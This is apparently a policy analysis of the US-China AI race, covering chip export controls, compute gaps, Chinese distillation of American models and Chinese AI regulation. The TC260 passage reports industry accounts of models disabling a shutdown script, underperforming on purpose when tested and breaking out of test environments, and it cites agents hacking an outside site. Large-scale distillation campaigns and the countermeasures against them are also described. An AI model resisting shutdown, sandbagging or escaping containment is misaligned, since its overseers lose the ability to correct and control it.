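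In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued two more rules. One made chip factories check more carefully whom they were really supplying. The other, the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers and would have limited China's use of data centres abroad, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and did not replace it for 18 months.

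The US government also reversed other controls. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which froze sales, but in July it told Nvidia that it would grant the licences. In September BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones, then suspended the change for a year in November. But in the summer of 2025 the government permanently ended an exemption that had let foreign-owned chip factories in China import American equipment without licences.

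The H200 rule of January 2026 replaced a presumption that export applications would be refused with case-by-case review. Nvidia may send China no more than half as many H200s as it sells to American users, the chips must pass tests in the United States, and the US government takes 25%. TIME cites a Center for a New American Security estimate that the rule would allow up to 890,000 chips, more than double the number the Center expected Chinese manufacturers to make in 2026. The limit had no practical effect because Beijing refused the chips.

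The biggest recent change is the rule on rented computing, which took effect on November 19, 2026, after a scandal over the diversion of Nvidia chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese-owned companies more compute than about 760 H100s provide. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, and that data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get one. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their chips made abroad, so TSMC and Samsung have paused some shipments to ByteDance and Baidu.

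BIS also says such rentals have been illegal since 2023, which surprised much of the industry. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the 2023 rule barred exports "for an entity" based in China but didn't say whether this covered chips the entity only rents.

How much compute the new rule cuts will depend on enforcement. The rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems, an exemption ByteDance could perhaps exploit because TikTok runs on one. It also doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States. BIS will judge licence applications one by one and has published no criteria. Still, the effects began quickly. Oracle had already cancelled a lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, and BIS has sent back applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for 1.12 million H200s for their data centres in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk calculates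 that approving them would have roughly doubled the compute that Chinese companies use abroad.

### The 16-fold American advantage

80,000 Hours says that the United States has "roughly 16 times China's AI computing power", a number that comes from IFP. The ratio can't cover all the AI chips in the two countries, because sixteen times China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents would be about 74 million. Epoch AI counted only about 20 million in the whole world in early 2026, and IFP's forecast of American production for the year would add about 17 million.

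ServerNews and Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) both report that IFP's ratio is for training compute, so it is closer to a comparison of leading developers than of countries. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta's superintelligence lab as the largest American developers, and it includes the chips they rent from other companies. A fair comparison would also include the chips Chinese developers rent. If a ratio of 16 left out rented chips that make up a third of China's frontier compute, including them would lower it to about 11.

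Other estimates differ mostly because they measure other things.

| Comparison | American advantage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All advanced AI chips in each country, 2024 | 5 times | AI Futures Project |
| Training compute, 2026 | 16 times | IFP |
| Leading labs, as Lin sees them | 10 to 100 times | eWeek |
| New AI computing power made per year | About 50 times | 80,000 Hours |

The fivefold figure is the best guide to what China could do in an emergency, and the 16-fold figure to what its companies can do now. Compute in both countries is spread over many companies and ordinary uses. The five big American developers together probably use less than half the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. In 2025 the AI Futures Project imagined China gathering two thirds of its chips into one national project, which would have had 10% of the world's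 compute, compared with 15% to 20% for the leading American company. So if the Chinese government took AGI seriously enough, it could shrink a 16-fold gap to about twofold without making any more chips. It would have to take the chips from companies that earn money with them, and there is no sign that it has begun to do so.

The 50-fold gap in production matters more over several years. Much of China's stock consists of American chips, so if the United States blocked smuggling and rental, China's total would grow only as fast as its own factories could make chips.

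### Whether electricity can make up for chips

China builds power stations much faster than the United States, and some investors think this will decide the contest. Mohit Kumar, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, told Fortune (2026) that China was "the big winner", partly because of its advantage in power generation. America's ageing grid may also limit how many data centres its companies can run.

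Cheap electricity lets China use less efficient chips. Huawei's 910C does a little over half as much calculation per unit of electricity as Nvidia's B300, according to the specifications Blablová and Rahman list. A Chinese data centre using 910Cs can match an American one using B300s with nearly twice the power, but it needs more than three times as many chips.

China lacks those chips. If all 812,000 chips Huawei shipped in 2025 were 910Cs, which draw about 700 watts each, running them all at once would take less than 0.6 gigawatts, not counting cooling. In August, China opened a data centre campus in Inner Mongolia with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. At its planned capacity, that campus could power more than a year's output of Huawei chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Huawei's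 own AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

Electricity would matter more if China had plenty of chips and American companies lacked the power to run theirs. The AI Futures Project expects the United States to find enough power through 2028 but thinks China would be in a strong position if the decisive period came in the 2030s.

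### Whether the controls restrain China or spur it on

Chinese developers say the controls hurt them. "Money has never been the problem for us", DeepSeek's Liang said in 2024, as quoted by TIME. He said the problem was bans on advanced chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, recently told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow down, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases. Anthropic, a competitor, also argues that a lack of compute holds Chinese labs back.

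Critics reply that the export controls pushed Chinese companies to become more efficient. They also argue, as Nvidia does, that the controls gave Huawei a protected market. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) notes that Chinese chip production sped up after the controls.

Export controls restrain China first, and the self-sufficiency they encourage comes slowly. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes the choice Chinese companies face between buying whatever gives the best model now and investing in chips that no foreign government can cut off. Bans on finished chips send customers to Huawei, while bans on chipmaking equipment and memory keep Huawei from serving them all. Selling China more chips now seems much less likely to weaken its push for self-sufficiency, because Beijing mostly turned down Nvidia's H200 when Washington offered it in 2026.

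### How long the shortage would last

Forecasters of Chinese self-sufficiency in chips often confuse market share with supply. TrendForce expects Chinese chips to take nearly 90% of the domestic market in 2026, and the bank UBS expects them to reach that share in 2028. Either forecast could come true while China was still badly short of chips, because Huawei's share rises whenever Nvidia's sales in China fall, even if Huawei makes no more chips.

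Forecasts of actual supply give later dates. IFP expected American-designed chips to provide about 65% of Chinese compute at the end of 2027. Blablová and Rahman expect China to remain at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade. The AI Futures Project thinks China could make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, or in the late 2030s if the United States and its allies strictly control equipment and components. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China's own planners expect to take ten years to catch up in chips.

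The shortage would almost certainly outlast a one-year American pause. CXMT and SMIC can't fix their yields and build enough new factories by the end of 2027, and the new rental rule should make the shortage worse during that year if BIS enforces it. China would still have enough computing power to keep improving its models, since it already rents as much as Anthropic was using in late 2025.

The American lead in computing power would probably outlast a three-year pause too, but this is much less certain. By late 2029, CXMT may have mastered a memory technology that its Korean rivals began selling seven years earlier, and that alone would let Huawei finish many more chips. American policy on chip exports is just as hard to predict, because it has reversed so many times in four years. A pause might also weaken the export controls. If American companies stopped training larger models, they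 might need fewer new chips, and Nvidia would then have more reason to press for sales to China.

The shortage may not last through a ten-year pause. Only the AI Futures Project's strict-enforcement forecast puts Chinese chip independence later than 2036, and that outcome would require the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to keep their controls tight the whole time.

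## How much Chinese progress depends on American models

The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, yet Chinese models are only about half a year behind, partly because Chinese developers learn from American models. If they depend heavily on those models, an American slowdown would slow China too.

### Distillation and other kinds of fast following

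A language model starts by learning to predict text, mostly from the internet. Its developer then improves it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and training strengthens the approaches that worked. This trial and error is expensive. American companies now use more than half their compute for such techniques, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

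Distillation is a short cut because it lets a weaker model imitate a stronger one's solutions instead of finding its own. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Many companies distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but American companies object when Chinese competitors distil American models without permission.

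Chinese companies also use American models for research, and people often call this distillation too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Zhipu used Claude to grade its own models' answers and score training data, and that Alibaba used Claude in research on model design.

Distillation is only one kind of fast following. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. They can use their scarce chips on methods that American companies have already proved, and pay far less for training data by waiting a few months. Espionage is another possible route. Just knowing that something can be done also helps. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other developers built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training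 compute.

### What American companies disclosed in 2026

Three American companies reported distillation campaigns in February. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and the model's response) to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them.

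The numbers Anthropic reported grew quickly. In a June letter, Anthropic said Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5 (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). In September, it attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The two periods overlap, so the counts can't be added. Anthropic also attributed 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, and 12 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

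American security agencies have since supported the accusation. On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "critical core" of their model development, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. When the US Commerce Department complained about distillation at a meeting in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment, according to the Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to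 train home-grown rivals*. A Fudan University commentary, *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), also calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique.

The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't check their counts of exchanges. Anthropic also cites distillation to argue for tighter American policy towards China. But Reuters independently reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that training on American models' output had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Many of the resulting models are small and built for particular jobs, so this finding doesn't show how much distillation helps China's best models. The exchange counts don't show that either, because one exchange might be a long worked solution and another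 a routine request for code.

### The Institute for Progress estimate

IFP, the think tank behind the 16-fold compute ratio, made the best-known attempt to measure the benefit. ChinaTalk says the ratio already includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP uses the past relationship between compute and capabilities to calculate that a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates, based partly on DeepSeek's published experiments, that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. That leaves a lag of about 6.5 months, close to the average that Epoch AI has measured.

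These figures imply a rate of growth. Suppose each doubling of the compute ratio adds the same number of months to the lead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. For that to hold, the compute behind the best models has to double every 3.25 months, and in a year it grows by a factor of:

16^(12/13) ≈ 13

Growth of 13-fold a year is probably too fast to come from extra chips alone. It presumably also reflects better algorithms and data, which let developers get more out of each chip. At that rate, 6.5 months of growth is two doublings, so distillation is worth as much to Chinese companies as having four times as many chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* makes the same comparison.

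More generally, if R is the compute ratio and g is the annual growth factor, the lead in months is 12 × ln(R) ÷ ln(g).

| Compute ratio | Growth per year | Lead from compute alone (months) | Months left to explain if the lag is 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13-fold | 13.0 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 13-fold | 10.8 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 13-fold | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 5-fold | 20.7 | 14.2 |
| 16 | 30-fold | 9.8 | 3.3 |

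The growth rate matters most, but it is hard to measure because it includes algorithmic improvements that companies keep secret. Moderate errors in the compute ratio matter less because the formula takes its logarithm. A ratio of five would explain nearly the whole lag without any copying, but that 2024 figure covers all the AI chips in each country and doesn't describe the leading developers.

The last column covers every reason why Chinese models are better than their compute predicts, including distillation, borrowed ideas, cheaper data and Chinese inventions, minus whatever the United States gains from having more and better-paid researchers. IFP therefore needs separate evidence about distillation, and that evidence is limited. DeepSeek was distilling its own model into smaller ones, and the benefit varied enormously between tests. Epoch AI found that distillation saved several times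 the initial training compute on a set of hard science questions, but hundreds of times or more on a mathematics test.

Broader tests suggest a smaller benefit than the mathematics result. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only part of the method, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on its benefit in this case. IFP's method equates a sixfold gain with 8.4 months and a twofold gain with 3.25 months. IFP's own figure falls between the two.

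Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington gives a similar estimate. He told Hindustan Times that the gap, which researchers there put at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk estimates that fast following as a whole saves China somewhat more than 6.5 months, and that the true lag is nearer nine months once unreleased American models are included. Together, these estimates imply that China would be more than 15 months behind without American help, but ChinaTalk settles on 13 to 14. Both adjustments could be right only if Chinese companies have another handicap besides compute, such as smaller staffs.

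America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the steady lag is itself a sign of distillation, because each Chinese release comes a few months after the American model it copies. This is weak evidence, because the lag would also stay steady without copying if both countries' compute grew at the same rate. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the compute gap hasn't changed much.

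### Borrowed ideas and Chinese inventions

A new idea that helps every company equally doesn't close the gap between them. If an algorithm doubles what each company can do with its chips, a company with a tenth of its rival's compute still has a tenth of its rival's effective compute. Epoch AI therefore asks whether companies with little compute gain more from new ideas than companies with a lot.

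Copying American work may save Chinese companies only some of the effort of developing advanced AI. Although a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, even a company that knows exactly what to copy may need three months for a new training run, and its rivals improve in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so borrowed ideas haven't spared them most of the research. Western developers can also learn from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that the developers of Inkling, a Western model, could legally learn from Moonshot's Kimi because Moonshot publishes the model's weights.

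Chinese companies have produced important ideas of their own. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the record a model keeps of the text it has already read, so the model needs less memory. Another DeepSeek method, GRPO, has a model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average, without training a second model to judge them. Both methods are especially useful to a company that is short of chips.

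Epoch AI still expects companies with more compute to invent faster, because they can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. Between them, OpenAI and Google developed the first reasoning models and the transformer design behind modern language models, and did much of the work on how models improve with scale. Both countries have strong researchers, though. More than half the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at the field's main conference, but many of them work in the United States.

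Chinese research also tends to follow American products. *The Imitation Trap*, from the newsletter AI Under Heaven, says China leads the world in efficiency research but argues that most of this work goes into products that imitate American ones. A person familiar with DeepSeek told the newsletter that without ChatGPT the company would probably be working on self-driving cars.

### Doubts about the importance of distillation

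Some American researchers think the alarm about distillation goes beyond the evidence. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict it. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, worries that talk of "distillation attacks" will make an ordinary research method sound criminal. In *The distillation panic*, he urges caution about hasty policy, but he thinks the amount of data MiniMax may have collected could meaningfully improve a model.

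Distillation has technical limits. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics contest, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models can also do worse on tests their developers did not have in mind, which may be one reason Chinese models do less well on private tests. Lambert says a developer usually needs to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to make a model reason well across many kinds of task. Chinese companies therefore still need a great many chips and skilled engineers.

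The closest thing to an experiment began in July, when ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that they could no longer distil other companies' models. According to a paraphrase by the Chinese outlet LatePost, he thought that copying Claude might let ByteDance keep closing the gap but would make it hard to pull ahead. The American outlet The Information reported another motive, which was to avoid angering the White House. Zhang acknowledged that giving up distillation was making ByteDance fall behind. His remark is second-hand and nobody has measured the effect, but ByteDance has more money and chips than most Chinese developers, so the remark is hard to reconcile with the view that distillation contributes little.

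### What countermeasures have achieved

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and screen requests for signs of distillation. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that Claude refuses, and it expects its measures to cost perhaps 5% to 7% of its revenue. It says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90% to 99% less data. OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

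Even a cut this large could leave a lot of data. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by 90%, about 15 million would remain, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to all three companies in February. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 into a smaller model takes around 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text, and thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, 1.5 million of them would contain about 12 billion tokens. That might be enough to copy some useful skills, though matching a frontier model takes far more.

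Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around the new safeguards. Hiding a model's reasoning also offers less protection in programming, because customers have to see the code they paid for. One company's defences may also send distillers to another. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to learn hacking skills from Claude Fable before it released GLM-5.3, then collected them from another American company's best model. Keeping a model from the general public seems to work better, since Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

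It is too early to see the effect of the countermeasures in Chinese models, because companies can still train on data they collected earlier and a new model takes months to build. DeepSeek is struggling with the new limits, according to a report that Tom's Hardware cites. But the American rule on rented chips followed soon after the countermeasures, so it will be difficult to tell which caused any slowdown.

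### How far American speed sets Chinese speed

Chinese companies have their own researchers and enough chips to keep improving their models even if American companies stopped improving theirs. Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier behind an American speedboat, who can sometimes go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. This comparison exaggerates China's dependence, because a water-skier sinks when the boat stops.

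IFP's estimate also measures how far behind China is, not how fast it moves. If Chinese compute and methods improved as quickly as American ones, Chinese models without distillation would advance at the same rate as American models but stay 13 months behind instead of 6.5. But many of the better methods come from American companies, so Chinese progress would probably slow if those companies stopped producing new ideas as well as new models to copy.

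A reasonable guess is that fast following saves Chinese developers three to eight months. The benefit would shrink as they caught up, because training on another model's outputs helps less when that model is only slightly better. To get ahead, Chinese companies would have to do the expensive trial and error themselves, with much less compute. Epoch AI points out that being close behind still makes it easier to jump ahead after a breakthrough, so copying could help China take the lead, though copying alone wouldn't be enough. Some researchers at Chinese companies doubt that copying would help much with recursive self-improvement, which may need sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation don't have.

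This dependence also makes it harder to tell whether China is racing. AI Under Heaven reports that Chinese equivalents typically appear roughly four to six months after a new American model. A country that feared losing a race might produce that pattern, but so would companies that move faster whenever there is something new to copy.

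## What Chinese regulation restrains

A Chinese company needs government approval before it can open a chatbot to the public, a requirement that doesn't exist in US federal law. Catherine Thorbecke, in an October column carried by Mint, called China's AI regulations burdensome and argued that American lawmakers can no longer use China as an excuse for inaction. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's Wire China article, which argues that China isn't racing to AGI, also credits the country for its steps on governance and safety. The strength of these arguments depends on what the rules restrain. Most of the rules govern the content that AI services give the public, and hardly any apply to training a more powerful model.

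### The binding rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, wrote most of the rules now in force, often jointly with other ministries.

| Rule | In force since | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation rules | March 2022 | Register algorithms that can sway public opinion |
| Deep synthesis rules | January 2023 | Register systems that generate images, voices or text |
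| Interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Pass a security assessment and file public services with the CAC |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Mark AI-made content visibly and in its metadata |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Nothing specific, because it sets tasks for the state |

The generative AI measures matter most. The CAC proposed a stricter version in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. That draft had no exemption for research and would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) noted that the CAC revised the draft significantly before the rules took effect on August 15. Companies now have to take effective steps to improve their training data, and models they don't offer to the public are exempt.

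The new article in the Cybersecurity Law commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, and to improve ethical norms and risk monitoring. AI Safety in China expects the legislature to keep adding AI provisions to existing laws one at a time.

In May 2026 the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The policy names "operational loss of control" as a risk. It may not bind companies very tightly, since Reuters calls it guidelines in the version of its report carried by The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), and rules in another version. China has begun drafting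 a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which would bind them tightly. Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI says it would be the first in the world, according to The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

### From training to approved release

A Chinese company can train a model larger than any it has built before without getting a licence or telling the CAC. The European Union imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, but China has no such threshold. The company can then test the model, use it internally and have it help build its successor, because the generative AI measures exempt all of these activities.

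The company's duties begin when it decides to offer the model to the public in mainland China. The rules then also cover how the model was trained. Poe Zhao, who runs the publication Hello China Tech, explains in the Indian Express article *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that regulators can then inspect the training data, how people labelled it, and the algorithms.

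The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, spelled out the checks in a technical document in 2024. The company's staff must read at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data and find at least 96% of them acceptable. The company also needs a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of these questions must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, but no more than 5% of those it is supposed to answer, so a company can't pass by building a chatbot that avoids politics altogether.

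TC260 lists 31 risks for these tests, starting with content that threatens state power or the socialist system and continuing through discrimination, trade secrets and privacy. It also asks developers to be careful with models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make a biological weapon, but it sets no test for any of these.

The company sends its results to the CAC's provincial office, which tries out the model itself before passing the application to Beijing. A developer who builds an app on somebody else's approved model needs only a simpler local registration. After launch, the company has to label its output, deal with illegal content and report serious security incidents to the authorities. Colville points out in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that the company doesn't have to tell the public about those incidents.

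The measures may not cover some open-weight releases. The CAC wrote them for companies that run a service, and a company that posts a model's weights on a foreign website may not be running one.

These rules would not slow a frontier training run much. Cleaning the data takes some effort, but the long wait for approval comes after training, and the company can train its next model in the meantime. Baidu, for example, showed its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but had to wait more than five months for approval before opening it to everyone on August 31. It kept developing the underlying model during the wait and announced a stronger version in June. The rules haven't kept the industry small either, since Bloomberg Intelligence counts nearly 1,000 large language models in China.

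The Chinese government probably slowed training more in 2026 by keeping out most of Nvidia's H200 chips, a decision that had little to do with AI safety.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese officials have put their concerns about powerful AI mostly into voluntary documents. The best known is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body.

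TC260's language about loss of control has become more direct. In 2024 it wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI acquiring resources by itself, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. In 2025 it added that AI might first make a sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence, and it adopted "trusted application, preventing loss of control" as a principle.

TC260 writes in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating trend" (自加速态势), in which models learn and optimise on their own and recursively improve themselves. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control. The committee also cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, did worse on purpose when they detected that they were being tested,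 or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems. The last of these sounds like the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

This is close to what worried American researchers say, and it is harder to dismiss than a line in a Party journal because it comes from a body that writes technical standards. But the same document calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) of AI governance. It also lists foreign export controls among AI's inherent safety risks, because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. TC260 doesn't propose slowing down in response to the self-accelerating trend.

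The framework has no legal force. Zhao notes that TC260 asks developers to check safety during training, but that outside evaluators have no right to the continuing access to Chinese labs that Amodei has proposed for American ones. The South Korean outlet OhmyNews reports in *자기 진화하는 AI, 인류의 위협인가 공공재인가* ("Self-evolving AI: threat to humanity or public good?") that the CAC still uses the framework's risk categories when it reviews filings, and that agents able to operate other software face much stricter review than plain text generators. If so, companies have much more reason to follow the framework when they prepare a launch than when they train a model for their own use.

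TC260 intends the framework to lead to more specific standards. A second OhmyNews article, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* ("China's chilling AI risk warning"), describes how the framework's categories pass into national standards, then into industry rules, and finally into company practice. China already has a standard for giving each AI agent a unique identity, so that someone can trace the agent's actions and withdraw its permissions.

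### Company promises and safety institutions

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a set of safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about what they found, but nobody can penalise a company that breaks these promises. Colville finds that many Chinese labs still withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no policy for whistleblowers.

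Zhipu has made a bigger promise. Its founder, Tang Jie, told employees in July 2026 that the company would invest in "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars to understand how AI makes decisions, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026). In the same speech, he set out a two-year project to build AI that improves itself. Billions would be a very large sum for Zhipu, which has raised about $10 billion this year. Tang has also suggested that safety problems may remain fairly low-level until models reach AGI, so the spending could come late.

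Unlike Britain, China has no single government institute that tests frontier models. The nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which leading Chinese institutions launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that the association's founders presented it as China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. The association links existing universities, laboratories and think tanks. It seems to exist largely to represent China abroad, and it can't stop a company from training or releasing a model.

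State researchers treat loss of control as a distant problem. One major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that AGI might escape control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The safety benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, included questions about a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* found, however, that the update for early 2025 gave results only for hallucination, in which a model makes things up.

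Safety results for the models fit this pattern. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving among the frontier models it monitors, while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

### Where AI legislation stands

China has no comprehensive AI law. The State Council announced in mid-2023 that it would work on one, and in March 2026 the justice minister promised to speed up research and legislation on AI that year. On November 3, Wang Ruomeng of the state planning agency said that the government would speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" AI law and set safety standards for AI's whole life cycle, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The national legislature closed a session three days later, and Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI law among those it passed.

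The government has not published a draft, so nobody outside it knows whether the law would limit training. Scholars at Zhejiang University published their own draft in October. Wang's remarks are ambiguous. The new rules would cover computing power as well as data and algorithms, and companies would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*. A rule on computing power could limit large training runs, but Wang spoke of "supporting" computing power, which suggests the planners mostly want more of it. He also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes (schemes that let companies experiment under relaxed rules) to make compliance easier.

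### Whether a racing country would regulate this way

These rules are a real burden on Chinese companies, which have to clean data, write test questions and wait for approval, then face more checks after launch. A government that cared only about speed would drop most of these requirements. The system would also help officials intervene if they came to fear a particular model, because they already know which companies offer powerful models, have tried many of those models themselves and can demand to see the training data.

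Most of the regulatory burden comes from political control, though. The Party censored websites and social media long before it had to deal with chatbots, and it would want chatbots to repeat its positions even if it thought AI was perfectly safe. Its willingness to delay a chatbot for months over what it might tell users about Party history is weak evidence that it would delay a more capable model over the risk of losing control of it. The safety framework also mixes political and safety aims. A researcher told China Daily (2025) that the 2025 version was meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term continuity of humankind. Of these, only national security and social stability have a large bureaucracy devoted to them.

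The government has also loosened its rules when they threatened growth. The clearest case was in 2023, when the CAC proposed to regulate research and then exempted it within four months. The measures commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces this phrase to a 2014 declaration by Xi. He thinks the government knows that development and security can conflict but insists on having both.

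The Wall Street Journal reports that Beijing responded to Claude Mythos with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it. Pushing companies to match an American advance fits the definition of racing better than anything in the national plans. The Journal gives no detail about who pushed or how hard, and the pressure seems to have concerned hacking and cyberdefence more than AGI. Still, the push came in the same year that the CAC and TC260 were warning about models that escape control, which suggests that Beijing puts keeping up ahead of safety when the two conflict.

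Regulation is therefore decent evidence that China isn't racing heedlessly, but poor evidence that it isn't racing at all. A country can regulate and race at the same time, as the United States did in 2026, when the Trump administration talked about beating China and also delayed Anthropic's newest models for weeks. Better evidence would be a Chinese official delaying a strong model because of what it could do, with no political content at stake, but there is no public case of that.

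### Whether Beijing could order a slowdown

The best evidence that the Chinese government could restrain AI companies is its campaign against technology companies in 2020 and 2021, which they could do little to resist. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. The sale would have raised about $34 billion, then a record. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion). That July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi, days after it had listed in New York. The same month the government banned companies from tutoring children in school subjects for profit, which wiped out most of a large industry.

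A halt to frontier training would be easier in one respect, because only a handful of Chinese companies have enough chips to attempt it. But it would be harder to check than the removal of an app from a store, which anyone can see, because training happens inside data centres, and a company may rent one abroad. Beijing could punish managers in China for what they did with chips in Malaysia, but only if it found out.

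China's inspectors may not be ready for that. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, said in September that China still lacks regular professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards in models, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). The plan is to combine companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators.

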